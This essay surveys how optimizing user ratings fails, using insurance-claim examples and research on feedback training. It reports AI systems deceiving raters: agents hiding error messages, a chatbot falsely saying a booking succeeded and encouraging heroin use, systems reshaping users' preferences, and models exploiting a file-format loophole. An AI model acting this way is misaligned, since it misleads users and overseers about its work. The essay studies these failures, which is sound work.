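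In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score means choosing partly for luck. If claims reviewers differ as much in luck as in skill, and both follow a bell curve, a reviewer whose ratings are 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point above average in skill. The result is disappointing but seldom harmful, because that reviewer is still probably better than most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

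The extremal variant is more dangerous because the relationship between satisfaction and correctness changes. Suppose the insurer used to approve only 50 claims, all valid. At that point, 80 of its decisions were correct, and 55% of claimants were satisfied. Both figures rose when it moved to Policy A, so an analyst could reasonably have concluded that satisfaction rises with correctness. But Policy A already approves nearly all the valid claims, so further gains in satisfaction come mostly from approving invalid ones.

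In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to measure. If the insurer under Policy A surveys only people whose claims it approved, measured satisfaction rises from 68.3% to 90%, even though its decisions stay the same. The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Reviewers whose bonuses depend on ratings could similarly approve the claims of whoever seems most likely to leave a bad rating.

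A strong correlation is not enough to prevent these failures. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of. Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the answers the system normally gives, because the third answer is too rare at first to affect it much. But a system that always chose the highest score would always give the third answer, which is the worst, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

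How much harm such selection does depends largely on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an independent error. If both follow a bell curve, the measure becomes less informative among the top-scoring options, but only very slowly. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the top scores can come mostly from huge errors, and selecting harder can then make the outcome worse. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower than the top 14% of options. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

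In the claims example, the error depends on the goal, because people with invalid claims are the ones who give higher ratings when the insurer decides wrongly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow for such dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, pushing up the measure still improves the goal on average. But in a heavy-tailed example where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, pushing up the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice, which would show how much of this danger applies to satisfaction scores.

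### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate a service usually see the result and little of the work behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects a system trained on their preferences. In the paper's model, a rater compares two attempts at a task and tends to choose the one that seems more valuable. If raters see everything, enough comparisons determine the relative value of each attempt, so training can find the best behaviour. But raters who see only part of an attempt have to guess the rest, and training then rewards whatever looks best to them.

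The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −10 if the agent hides it, since the user will discover the problem later. Not trying at all is worth 0. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, the empty log seems to be worth −2. That is better than the −5 for an honest error message, so the agent learns to hide its failures. The honest error message gets the better rating only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 50% likely.

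A system can look better to raters than one that behaves as well as possible, because it leads them to overestimate it more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An insurer's software could do this by sending an approval letter that leaves out the patient's share of the bill.

The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a system does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next. Insurance reviewers would be overjustifying if they wrote four pages to defend every decision while urgent requests waited.

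Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must involve at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that chance plays no part in what raters see and that they choose fairly rationally given their beliefs. The second assumption is generous to raters, and Lang and colleagues expect real problems to be at least as bad.

A designer who knows what raters see and believe can correct for some of this. In four small simulated tests, training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary training found it in none. But sometimes ratings don't contain the information needed to make the correction. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no number of ratings will show how much the user minds the agent doing so.

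### Systems that change what people want

A system can also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a user whose standards can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first, Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist and would rate this at −100. Once the system has turned him into one, he rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him the theories despite the initial loss, because the total is positive by the third exposure.

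It is hard to say whether the system should serve Bob's original views or his final ones. If only his original views count, it will leave him alone. But by the same rule, if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. The rule can also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served his original wish would keep him writing. If only the final views count, the system is free to change people's views to whichever are easiest to satisfy.

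Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find flaws in all of them. Most can reward the system for influencing people in ways those people would object to. Others are so cautious that they often allow the system only to do nothing. One of these permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. The deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often real services change their users.

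Optimizing only for immediate ratings doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to spend weeks changing someone's opinions, but it also ignores delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users at first but makes them trust the recommendations less later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

This kind of influence is also hard to detect before launch. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions changed the user's tastes, and found that even in this very basic setting, optimizing the measure too hard could harm the goal. They point out that tests on a fixed set of past data miss such effects because the new system can't influence choices people have already made.

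### Choices that people regret

Even when a system doesn't change people's preferences, their behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine.

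Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos. An impulsive side of the user reacts to each item and may go straight on to the next. A reflective side decides whether to visit the platform at all, and whether to continue when the impulsive side isn't hooked. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
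- *W* is the value of the time it takes, if spent elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

For someone who uses the platform, the averages are

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those consumed after the interest had run out. Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5. If nothing hooks the user, an average session has 2 items and a net value of 4. If *p* rises to 0.5, the session grows to 3 items and the value falls to 3. At 0.8, the user consumes 6 items and gains nothing. Above 0.8, the user's reflective side expects a loss and stops visiting. The platform therefore sees everything seem to improve until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg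 and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of zero.

Session length alone doesn't show which kind of improvement the platform has made. If it makes its content interesting for longer, so that *q* is 0.75 and *p* is 0, the average session has 4 items and a value of 8. If it leaves *q* at 0.5 and makes the content more compulsive, so that *p* is two thirds, the average session also has 4 items, but its value is only 2.

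Maximising session length works reasonably well if none of the content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. Equal value matters because a long series of instructional videos can hold people's attention longer than one short video that teaches the same thing. A platform can look for signs of trouble by asking people how they feel after sessions of different lengths, or by checking whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

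### When maximising satisfaction is harmless

These models suggest that a designer can safely maximise satisfaction if users can judge whether a decision was correct, see its consequences before they rate it, and bear any harm it causes themselves. A driver who rates a navigation app on arrival nearly meets these conditions. The driver knows whether the directions led to the right place and how long the trip took, and is the one who loses time if the route is slow. But the driver may not know that there was a faster route, and people who live along a shortcut put up with the traffic.

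Health insurance meets these conditions badly. Few patients know their plan's rules well enough to tell whether a refusal was right. They may rate an approval before they have had the treatment, and other people pay most of the bill. Even a claimant who knows that a claim is invalid can be glad of the money. Cost sharing helps with this, because people have less reason to welcome a needless operation if they have to pay part of the bill.

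Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences this prediction. A shopping assistant can therefore get a good rating by making a product sound better than it is. If the rating comes after the product has arrived, exaggerating no longer helps. In their study with 200 participants, people first gave two shopping chatbots almost the same rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71.

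Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences can also work. The simulation may be inaccurate, but as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone. It is harder to keep the errors independent in this way when decisions have long and complicated effects. For example, simulating the effects of refusing a scan requires guessing what the scan would have shown.

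The three conditions don't cover everything, either. After Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he can see exactly what the system has done and bears the consequences, yet he still approves. A designer would also need some assurance that the system isn't changing its users' standards and that their ratings match their considered views. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, lists when a system can safely optimise a proxy as one of the field's most important open problems.

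### Experts' standards are proxies too

A defender of user ratings can reply that nobody observes correctness directly, so the mathematics of Goodhart's law applies to the verdicts of auditors and appeal reviewers as much as to user ratings. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that if a system follows a single "correct" standard, someone has to choose that standard, and the choice is a value judgment. For some questions there is no better authority than the user. An expert can check a chatbot's medical answer for accuracy but can't tell whether the patient found it kind.

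For insurance claims, the reply is weaker if the experts' mistakes are random. Suppose auditors misjudge 10% of decisions, regardless of whom the mistake favours. They would then mark about 84 of Policy A's 100 decisions as correct and 66 of Policy B's. The gap would shrink from 23 to about 18, but A would still be ahead, and would be as long as the auditors were right more than half the time. Claimants' ratings reverse the order because their errors all favour approval.

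Experts can also be biased in one direction. If the insurer pays its auditors and they uphold every denial, a system that denied all 100 claims would get a perfect score, although only 30 of its decisions would be correct. Auditors may also lack information. If they read only the claim file, software trained to win their approval could learn to produce convincing files, a form of deceptive inflation that misleads experts instead of users.

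An insurer therefore has reason to use both claimants' ratings and auditors' assessments, since claimants tend to err towards approval and auditors may err towards denial. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal so that their errors partly cancel out, but leave the method to future work. Simply averaging the two scores would still give some credit for approving invalid claims. The insurer could instead use low ratings to select cases for closer auditing, and let the auditors, with access to the missing documents, decide whether the claimant was right.

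## Methods for turning feedback into a changed objective

Once auditors have confirmed that some decisions were wrong, the insurer must then work out what to change. The objective may leave out something that matters or penalise one kind of mistake too lightly. Or the objective may be sound and the training data bad. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes improvement as a cycle: a system makes decisions, people analyse the records, and developers deploy a revised version. Most ways of using complaints belong to the second stage, when people can still check what a complaint means before it changes the system.

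### Finding what the objective leaves out

Users sometimes notice faults that the designers never thought to measure. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which users investigated a system themselves. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out. Other users tried the software on more pictures and compared results, including some that were evidence against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but users tried things its team had not anticipated.

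Shen and colleagues divide users' investigations of automated systems into four stages. Someone notices a problem, others hear about it, they test possible explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. Users can do their part without knowing how the software works. Small business owners on Yelp, for example, checked whether the review filter was biased against businesses that didn't advertise there. Users can also find problems that professional testing misses. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images, then learned from users after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

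These investigations depended on people happening to find each other online. Later work makes reporting more systematic. FeedAIde helps app users report a problem, and Dai and colleagues propose aggregating many such reports about one system.

Even a well-documented complaint doesn't supply a new term for the objective. Designers have to find a way to measure the problem, check how common it is among people who didn't complain, and decide how much it should count. Suppose patients tell the insurer that they wait too long for decisions. In the example from the start, System A's mistakes cost $140,000 and System B's cost $180,000, so A looked better. If each handles 1,000 requests, and A takes 9 days on average while B takes 4, then

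total cost of A = $140,000 + (9,000 × cost of a day's wait)

total cost of B = $180,000 + (4,000 × cost of a day's wait)

B is better if avoiding a day's wait is worth more than $8. The comments show that waiting matters to patients, but the insurer needs other evidence, such as how much patients' health declines while they wait, to estimate that value in dollars.

### Changing the cost of each error

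Disputes can also show that the objective contains the right errors but gives them the wrong costs. Suppose the software estimates that a request has a chance *p* of being valid. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful approval (a "false positive") and c_FN the cost of a wrongful denial (a "false negative"). On average,

cost of approving = (1 − p) × c_FP

cost of denying = p × c_FN

Approval is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule

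approve if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval are equally bad, the threshold for approval is 0.5. If the insurer then concludes that a wrongful denial is three times as bad as it had assumed, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The software would now approve a request with a 40% chance of being valid, which it would previously have denied, even though its estimate of that chance hasn't changed.

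The rule needs adjusting if the software cannot deny requests and instead sends doubtful ones to a reviewer, as at EviCore. If a review costs $50, a wrongful approval costs $1,000, and reviewers never make mistakes, automatic approval is cheaper only when a request is more than 95% likely to be valid. If reviewers wrongly deny 10% of valid requests, and each wrongful denial costs $4,000, the threshold falls to about 68%. At $12,000 per wrongful denial, it falls to about 43%. An insurer therefore has to consider wrongful denials when it sets its software's threshold, even if it leaves every denial to a doctor.

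Correcting labels has a different effect from changing the weights given to wrong approvals and wrong denials. Suppose 400 of 1,000 similar-looking requests are valid, and the software correctly gives each a 40% chance of being valid. With a threshold of 0.5, which weights both errors equally, it denies them all. Even if all 400 patients with valid requests won on appeal, better labels wouldn't change the estimate, because it was already right. The software will keep denying such requests until someone changes the weights.

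Suppose that past reviewers wrongly refused half of the valid requests of this kind, so the software learned to estimate a 20% chance that such a request is valid. Correcting the labels raises the estimate to 40%. At a threshold of 0.5, the software still denies all of these requests, but at 0.25 the correction leads it to approve them.

An audit of randomly chosen requests can help show which repair is needed. If the system gave a group of requests a 20% chance of being valid and 40% turn out to be valid, the scores are wrong. If 20% are valid and people still object to the denials, they probably disagree with how the system weighs wrongful denials against wrongful approvals. Appealed cases alone can't settle this because people with valid requests are more likely to appeal, a problem known as selective labels.

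Developers sometimes mix up the two repairs by counting every valid request three times in training and keeping the threshold at 0.5. A request with a true chance of 25% then gets a score of 50%, because the model sees three valid copies for every three invalid requests. If the model is flexible enough to learn these proportions, it makes the same decisions as it would with unweighted training and a threshold of 0.25. But the score no longer shows how likely a request is to be valid, so a reviewer who reads it that way will overestimate the chance.

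The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how an existing threshold weighs the two kinds of error. If software approves everything above 75% and denies the rest, it treats a wrongful approval as three times as bad as a wrongful denial. Managers who chose 75% because it sounded careful may not have intended that weighting.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for systems to allow for designers not meaning exactly what they wrote. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She designs its objective for places with only grass and dirt paths, so she never mentions lava. A robot that took the objective literally would drive through lava if that was the shortest way.

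Inverse reward design treats Alice's objective as a clue to what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

chance of writing an objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot uses this formula to infer what she probably wants from what she wrote.

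Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice could write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass", and she wrote "avoid grass". If grass matters to her, avoiding it is worth 10 and ignoring it is worth 7. If it doesn't matter, avoiding it is worth 9, because of the detours, and ignoring it is worth 10. With β at 1, she would write "avoid grass" 95% of the time if grass matters and 27% of the time if it doesn't. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should therefore be 78% confident that grass matters.

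The calculation gives a different result for lava because Alice's design setting contained none. An objective that penalised lava would have worked exactly as well there as one that didn't, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her failure to mention it and stays as unsure as before. If it also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid with targets, dirt, grass and lava. A robot that took its objective literally crossed the lava, but one using the method avoided it. The second robot also avoided places where one sensor indicated a target and another indicated grass, and headed for a target that both sensors indicated. It still avoided lava in harder versions where the designer gave it no category for lava. The method did much better than taking the objective literally, but these were small artificial worlds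 in which everything unfamiliar was dangerous. Elsewhere, the same caution could make a system avoid useful things just because they are new.

An insurer could use the same reasoning. If its staff designed an objective around routine scans, the lack of a penalty for delay is little evidence of how much delay matters for cancer patients. The software should send cancer patients' requests to a doctor instead of treating delay as harmless. A later ruling that a cancer patient waited too long would be further evidence of what the objective should have been.

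*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several objectives. Designers write a separate objective for each setting, and the software searches for a single objective that explains them all. Designers found this easier than writing a single objective for all settings, and the results were better. Insurance staff could write one objective for routine scans and another for emergencies.

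### Tracing complaints to bad training data

Sometimes the objective is fine, but the model has learned from bad records. Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, describe a marketing company that predicts which of an online shop's customers are about to leave. If the shop adds a step to its checkout, the data the company collects from the site can go wrong, and the next version of the model may predict far too few departures. The shop sees a sudden drop in a chart and complains, but nobody knows yet which predictions are wrong or which training records caused the errors.

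Wu and colleagues built a system called Rain to find training records that contribute to a wrong total. A user states what the total should have been, or that it should be higher or lower. Rain ranks the training records by how much removing each one would move the total in that direction. It then removes the highest-ranked records, retrains the model and repeats the process.

Retraining the model separately for every record would take too long, so Rain uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a record from the training data using the existing model. Suppose a model learns from 100 past requests, of which reviewers approved 40, and gives every new request a 40% chance of approval. The influence function estimates that removing one refusal would raise this chance by 0.4 percentage points, and the true rise is 0.404. For 20 refusals, it estimates 8 points, but the true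 rise is 10. The estimate gets worse as more records are removed, so it helps to retrain along the way.

Wu and colleagues tested Rain by planting errors in existing data and checking whether it could find them. One model predicted whether two entries described the same publication, and the researchers had reversed half of the labels for matching pairs. After a single complaint about the total, Rain scored 0.99 on a measure where a nearly perfect ranking scores about 1. A common alternative, which looks for records that the model fits badly, scored 0.35. It fails when many errors are of the same kind, because the model learns them and they no longer stand out.

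A complaint about a total can be more useful than many complaints about single cases. In a test with handwritten digits, researchers relabelled some of the 1s as 7s. One complaint giving the correct number of 1s led to a nearly perfect ranking, while a method that relied on individually marked mistakes needed more than 200 of them to reach a score of 0.87. A hospital that tells an insurer "you approved 40 of our 100 knee operations, and it should have been about 60" may therefore help more than many separate appeals would.

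Rain did much worse on emails from the energy company Enron, where it scored 0.12 in one test and 0.40 in another. Complaints that gave the wrong number still worked fairly well if they had the direction of the error right. Those that got the direction wrong led Rain to the wrong records.

This last result matters because the researchers generated the complaints from the correct answers, while real complainants may be mistaken or want something they aren't entitled to. A hospital that requests many needless operations could make the same complaint about its approval rate. Rain would then list good records, because it looks for records whose deletion would satisfy the complaint, so someone should check them before deleting them.

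### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers can also use ratings directly to train a language model. Many training methods need comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Chatbot users usually see one answer and, if they react at all, click thumbs up or thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can learn from these single ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

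The method compares the model in training with a copy from before training began. For each rated answer, *r* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give it, and *z* is the average shift across answers, which serves as the reference point. Training tries to make these values as large as possible:

value of a thumb up = λ_up × σ(β × (r − z))

value of a thumb down = λ_down × σ(β × (z − r))

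The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the objective improves when the model makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The setting β determines how quickly the curve levels off. The two λ weights determine how much each thumbs up and each thumbs down counts. If users give 900 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, for example, a developer can make the two groups count equally by weighting each thumbs down nine times as heavily.

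Because the curve levels off, a rating matters less once the probability of the rated answer has changed a lot. With β at 1 and *z* at 0, a liked answer that has become 20 times more likely, or 20 times less likely, has less than a fifth of its original effect on training. This gives some protection against accidental ratings, but an unusual rating that was right may also have little effect.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization doesn't know why a user pressed a thumb. If users like a wrong answer, it makes that answer more likely. A developer who also has some measure of correctness can instead train a reward model to predict the thumbs and add its prediction to the objective as a weighted term:

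score = correctness + (w × predicted satisfaction)

The choice of *w* can determine which policy scores higher. In the claims example, Policy A made 93% of decisions correctly and satisfied 68.3% of claimants, while Policy B approved every claim, made 70% of decisions correctly and satisfied 90% of claimants. Policy B scores higher than Policy A only if *w* is above about 1.06.

### Satisfaction as a target or as a constraint

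When satisfaction is a weighted term in the objective, raising it always raises the score, which creates a constant incentive to give up correct decisions for happier users. A constraint removes that incentive once satisfaction is high enough. If the insurer asks for as many correct decisions as possible while keeping at least 60% of claimants satisfied, the system will choose A over B, even though B satisfies more claimants. Training software often enforces a constraint with a weight on satisfaction that rises while satisfaction is too low and falls to zero once it is high enough.

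The minimum still has to be realistic. Say 90% of people with approved claims are satisfied, and 20% of people with denied claims are. To reach a minimum of 75% satisfaction, the insurer must approve at least 79 of the 100 claims. Only 70 are valid, so even a perfect reviewer would have to approve 9 invalid ones. If the minimum is 90%, the insurer has to approve every claim.

Constraining the decisions and improving satisfaction in other ways would be safer. Suppose the insurer keeps every decision under Policy A but writes clearer letters, and satisfaction among people with denials rises from 20% to 40%. Overall satisfaction rises from 68.3% to 74.5% with no additional mistakes. The insurer could also set a minimum for a measure that depends less on the outcome, such as the share of people with denials who understood the reason. This is not entirely safe either, since the reason given in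 a clear letter can be false.

### Turning a comment into a scoring rubric

A written comment contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but training needs numbers. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) convert comments into numbers with a rubric, a list of criteria for marking work. They study AI assistants that do office and research tasks with files, such as turning spreadsheets into a report. The user gives one score and one comment on the finished work, then moves on. A model trained only on this attempt may learn what was wrong with it but not get an example of a better one.

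A method called Self-Rewarded Exploration saves a copy of the files before the assistant starts. After the user responds, an unchanged copy of the original model reads the task, the assistant's work, the score and the comment, and writes a rubric. For example, a complaint that the totals don't match the source file can become a criterion that they match. The assistant then repeats the task seven times in separate copies of the files, without access to the comment. The unchanged model marks each new attempt against the rubric up to three times and normally takes the middle score.

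Training depends on how each attempt compares with the other six:

advantage = (attempt's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If the model scores all seven attempts too high by the same amount, their advantages stay the same because the average rises by that amount too.

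The method leaves the user's score out of the calculation because the model tends to give higher scores than the user would. Suppose the model gives seven new attempts an average of 0.6, while the user would have given them 0.4. The user gave the original attempt 0.5, so it was better than most of the new ones. But if training put all eight scores in one group, 0.5 would fall below the average of about 0.59, and the assistant would learn to avoid its better work.

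Tan and colleagues examined 100 groups of attempts and found 54 in which the original attempt was clearly better than average. In 29 of those 54, adding the user's score to the group would have given the original attempt a negative advantage. The user's judgment still influences training through the rubric, but the score isn't used in the comparison.

On 200 new research tasks, a small Google model scored 21.3 out of 100 before training and 41.2 after training on 1,800 tasks this way. When it learned only from the original attempts and their scores, it reached 37.0, or 38.4 with twice as many updates. When it wrote its rubrics from the task description, without any feedback, it reached 37.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with rubrics that needed no user feedback, and the comments and scores added about 4 points.

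The feedback also came from a larger AI model that played the user and had a hidden marking scheme. Real users know less about what a task requires and may praise work because it looks good. In a shorter test, the researchers made the simulated user's comments misleading 80% of the time. The trained model scored 29.0, which was above the untrained model but only slightly better than the 28.2 it reached without feedback.

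At first, the simulated user sometimes gave partial credit for plain-text files named as Word documents, and models in training increasingly exploited this. The researchers added an automatic check that gives a score of zero to any file in the wrong format, regardless of how the simulated user rates its contents.

### Recording why an appeal succeeded

An overturned appeal is stronger evidence than a comment, but a system can learn the wrong lesson from the ruling alone, as in the MRI example. Du and colleagues, whose system handles sellers' appeals at Amazon, try to avoid this by recording what the second reviewer did.

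For each past case, a language model reads the reviewers' notes and arranges them in four layers:

- Evidence is the material in the file, such as an invoice.
- An action is a check that a reviewer performed, such as comparing the invoice with a register of suppliers.
- A factor is what the check implied, such as a confirmed relationship with the supplier.
- The decision is to approve or reject the appeal.

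Where the reviewers disagreed, the system links the first reviewer's factor to the one that replaced it. When a new appeal arrives, it finds similar past cases and looks up which checks settled the same disagreement. It then searches the new file for the evidence those checks require. If something essential is missing, it returns "request more information" and names the missing document. For the MRI, it would record that someone had to look for the physiotherapist's notes, and would request them the next time they were missing from a letter.

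The system changes its decisions by adding cases to a library that the model consults, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. A mistaken lesson is therefore easier to remove than if it were stored in the weights, but the method doesn't change the objective the developers trained the model on.

Agreement with the second reviewers rose from 70.8% to 95.8%, but the test was very small. Du and colleagues describe a test set of 27 cases, although the percentages correspond to agreement on 17 and 23 cases out of 24. The version that could request information but had no library agreed on 21, so the library's apparent benefit comes from two cases. Even agreement on 23 of 24 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 79%.

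The reviewers had approved 19 of the 27 appeals, so a system that approved everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. A request for more information could also count as agreement if the reviewer had relied on a check that couldn't be done from the file alone. That is a reasonable way to score a cautious assistant, but 95.8% agreement doesn't mean the assistant reached the same verdict that often.

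Results from live use are more convincing. The system's recommendation matched the reviewer's decision in 132 of its first 136 cases, and it never recommended approving a seller whom the reviewer rejected. According to the published figures, in three of the four disagreements the system requested more information and the reviewer rejected the seller.

Health insurance needs a similar option. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* includes a task in which software predicts the result of an appeal from a short description, and one possible answer is that the description is insufficient. An appeal described only as "My hospital stay was denied" could go either way. A description that names Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, is much more informative, because on some California plans reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials of the drug. The descriptions leave out the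 reviewers' reasoning, which often reveals the result and which no patient would have before appealing.

### When past decisions mislead

Appealed cases may be the hardest to learn from. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on about 72,000 eBay disputes between buyers and sellers. The model predicted the winner correctly in 96% of disputes without an appeal, 88% of those with one appeal and 80% of those with two. These figures don't fit the study's overall accuracy of about 86%, so the exact levels are uncertain. But a decline makes sense, because appealed disputes tend to be closer and people often add information along the way. A company that tests its software on all disputes could therefore overestimate how well the software handles appeals.

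Showing a model similar past cases has its own risks. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether models follow the written rules or the decisions recorded for earlier cases. They wrote requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments under the policies of nine real companies and agencies, and kept 65 that were close calls. They paired each request with three nearly identical past cases and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases.

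In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts when given no past cases. The model was then given three similar complaints that the rules clearly didn't support. It approved the request every time when the record showed that Airbnb had approved those complaints, and never when it showed that Airbnb had denied them.

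Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8.

Past cases can skew a model's decisions even when the recorded decisions are removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing cases that clearly didn't. For example, a cold shower seems minor next to a flat with no running water. Even correctly recorded decisions could reduce agreement with human judges. When a keyword search supplied the past cases, Opus agreed with the judges 19.7 percentage points less often than when it saw none, and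 Sol 15.4 points less often.

These effects are probably larger than most companies would see, because the researchers chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered and wrote past cases to resemble them. When they used past cases written for another randomly chosen request under the same policy, they found no clear effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek. But when a keyword search picked the closest matches from other requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval still raised its approval rate by 25.1 percentage points. Close calls are also common among appeals, and a library of appeals is designed to retrieve the most similar ones. If a reviewer wrongly overturns a denial, the software may repeat the mistake in every similar case.

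Amazon's system may be less vulnerable, since it looks for the checks behind a decision and requires evidence for them in the new file, but Du and colleagues didn't test this by putting wrong decisions in the library. A company could do so with Yao and colleagues' procedure, by reversing the stored decisions in a test copy, rerunning the same appeals and counting how many results change. It should repeat the test whenever it switches models, because even models from the same company reacted very differently.

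## Training experiments that use ratings as the reward

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes liked answers more likely, regardless of why users liked them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested where this can lead by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

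A second language model played the users. It rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, using a description of what the user wanted. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth, and trained the chatbot on both. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts, spread over four settings and 28 narrower topics such as gambling or hotel reservations.

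### What the chatbot learned

In the therapy setting, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as drug use, theft or violence. The chatbot discouraged them before training and encouraged them afterwards. One user, a chef who had survived an overdose, was thinking of taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called a small hit "a great idea".

In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to hide them. This is roughly what Lang and colleagues' theory predicts when raters see only part of the work. The chatbot told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that it had reserved their table when it hadn't. In other conversations it tried to talk people out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

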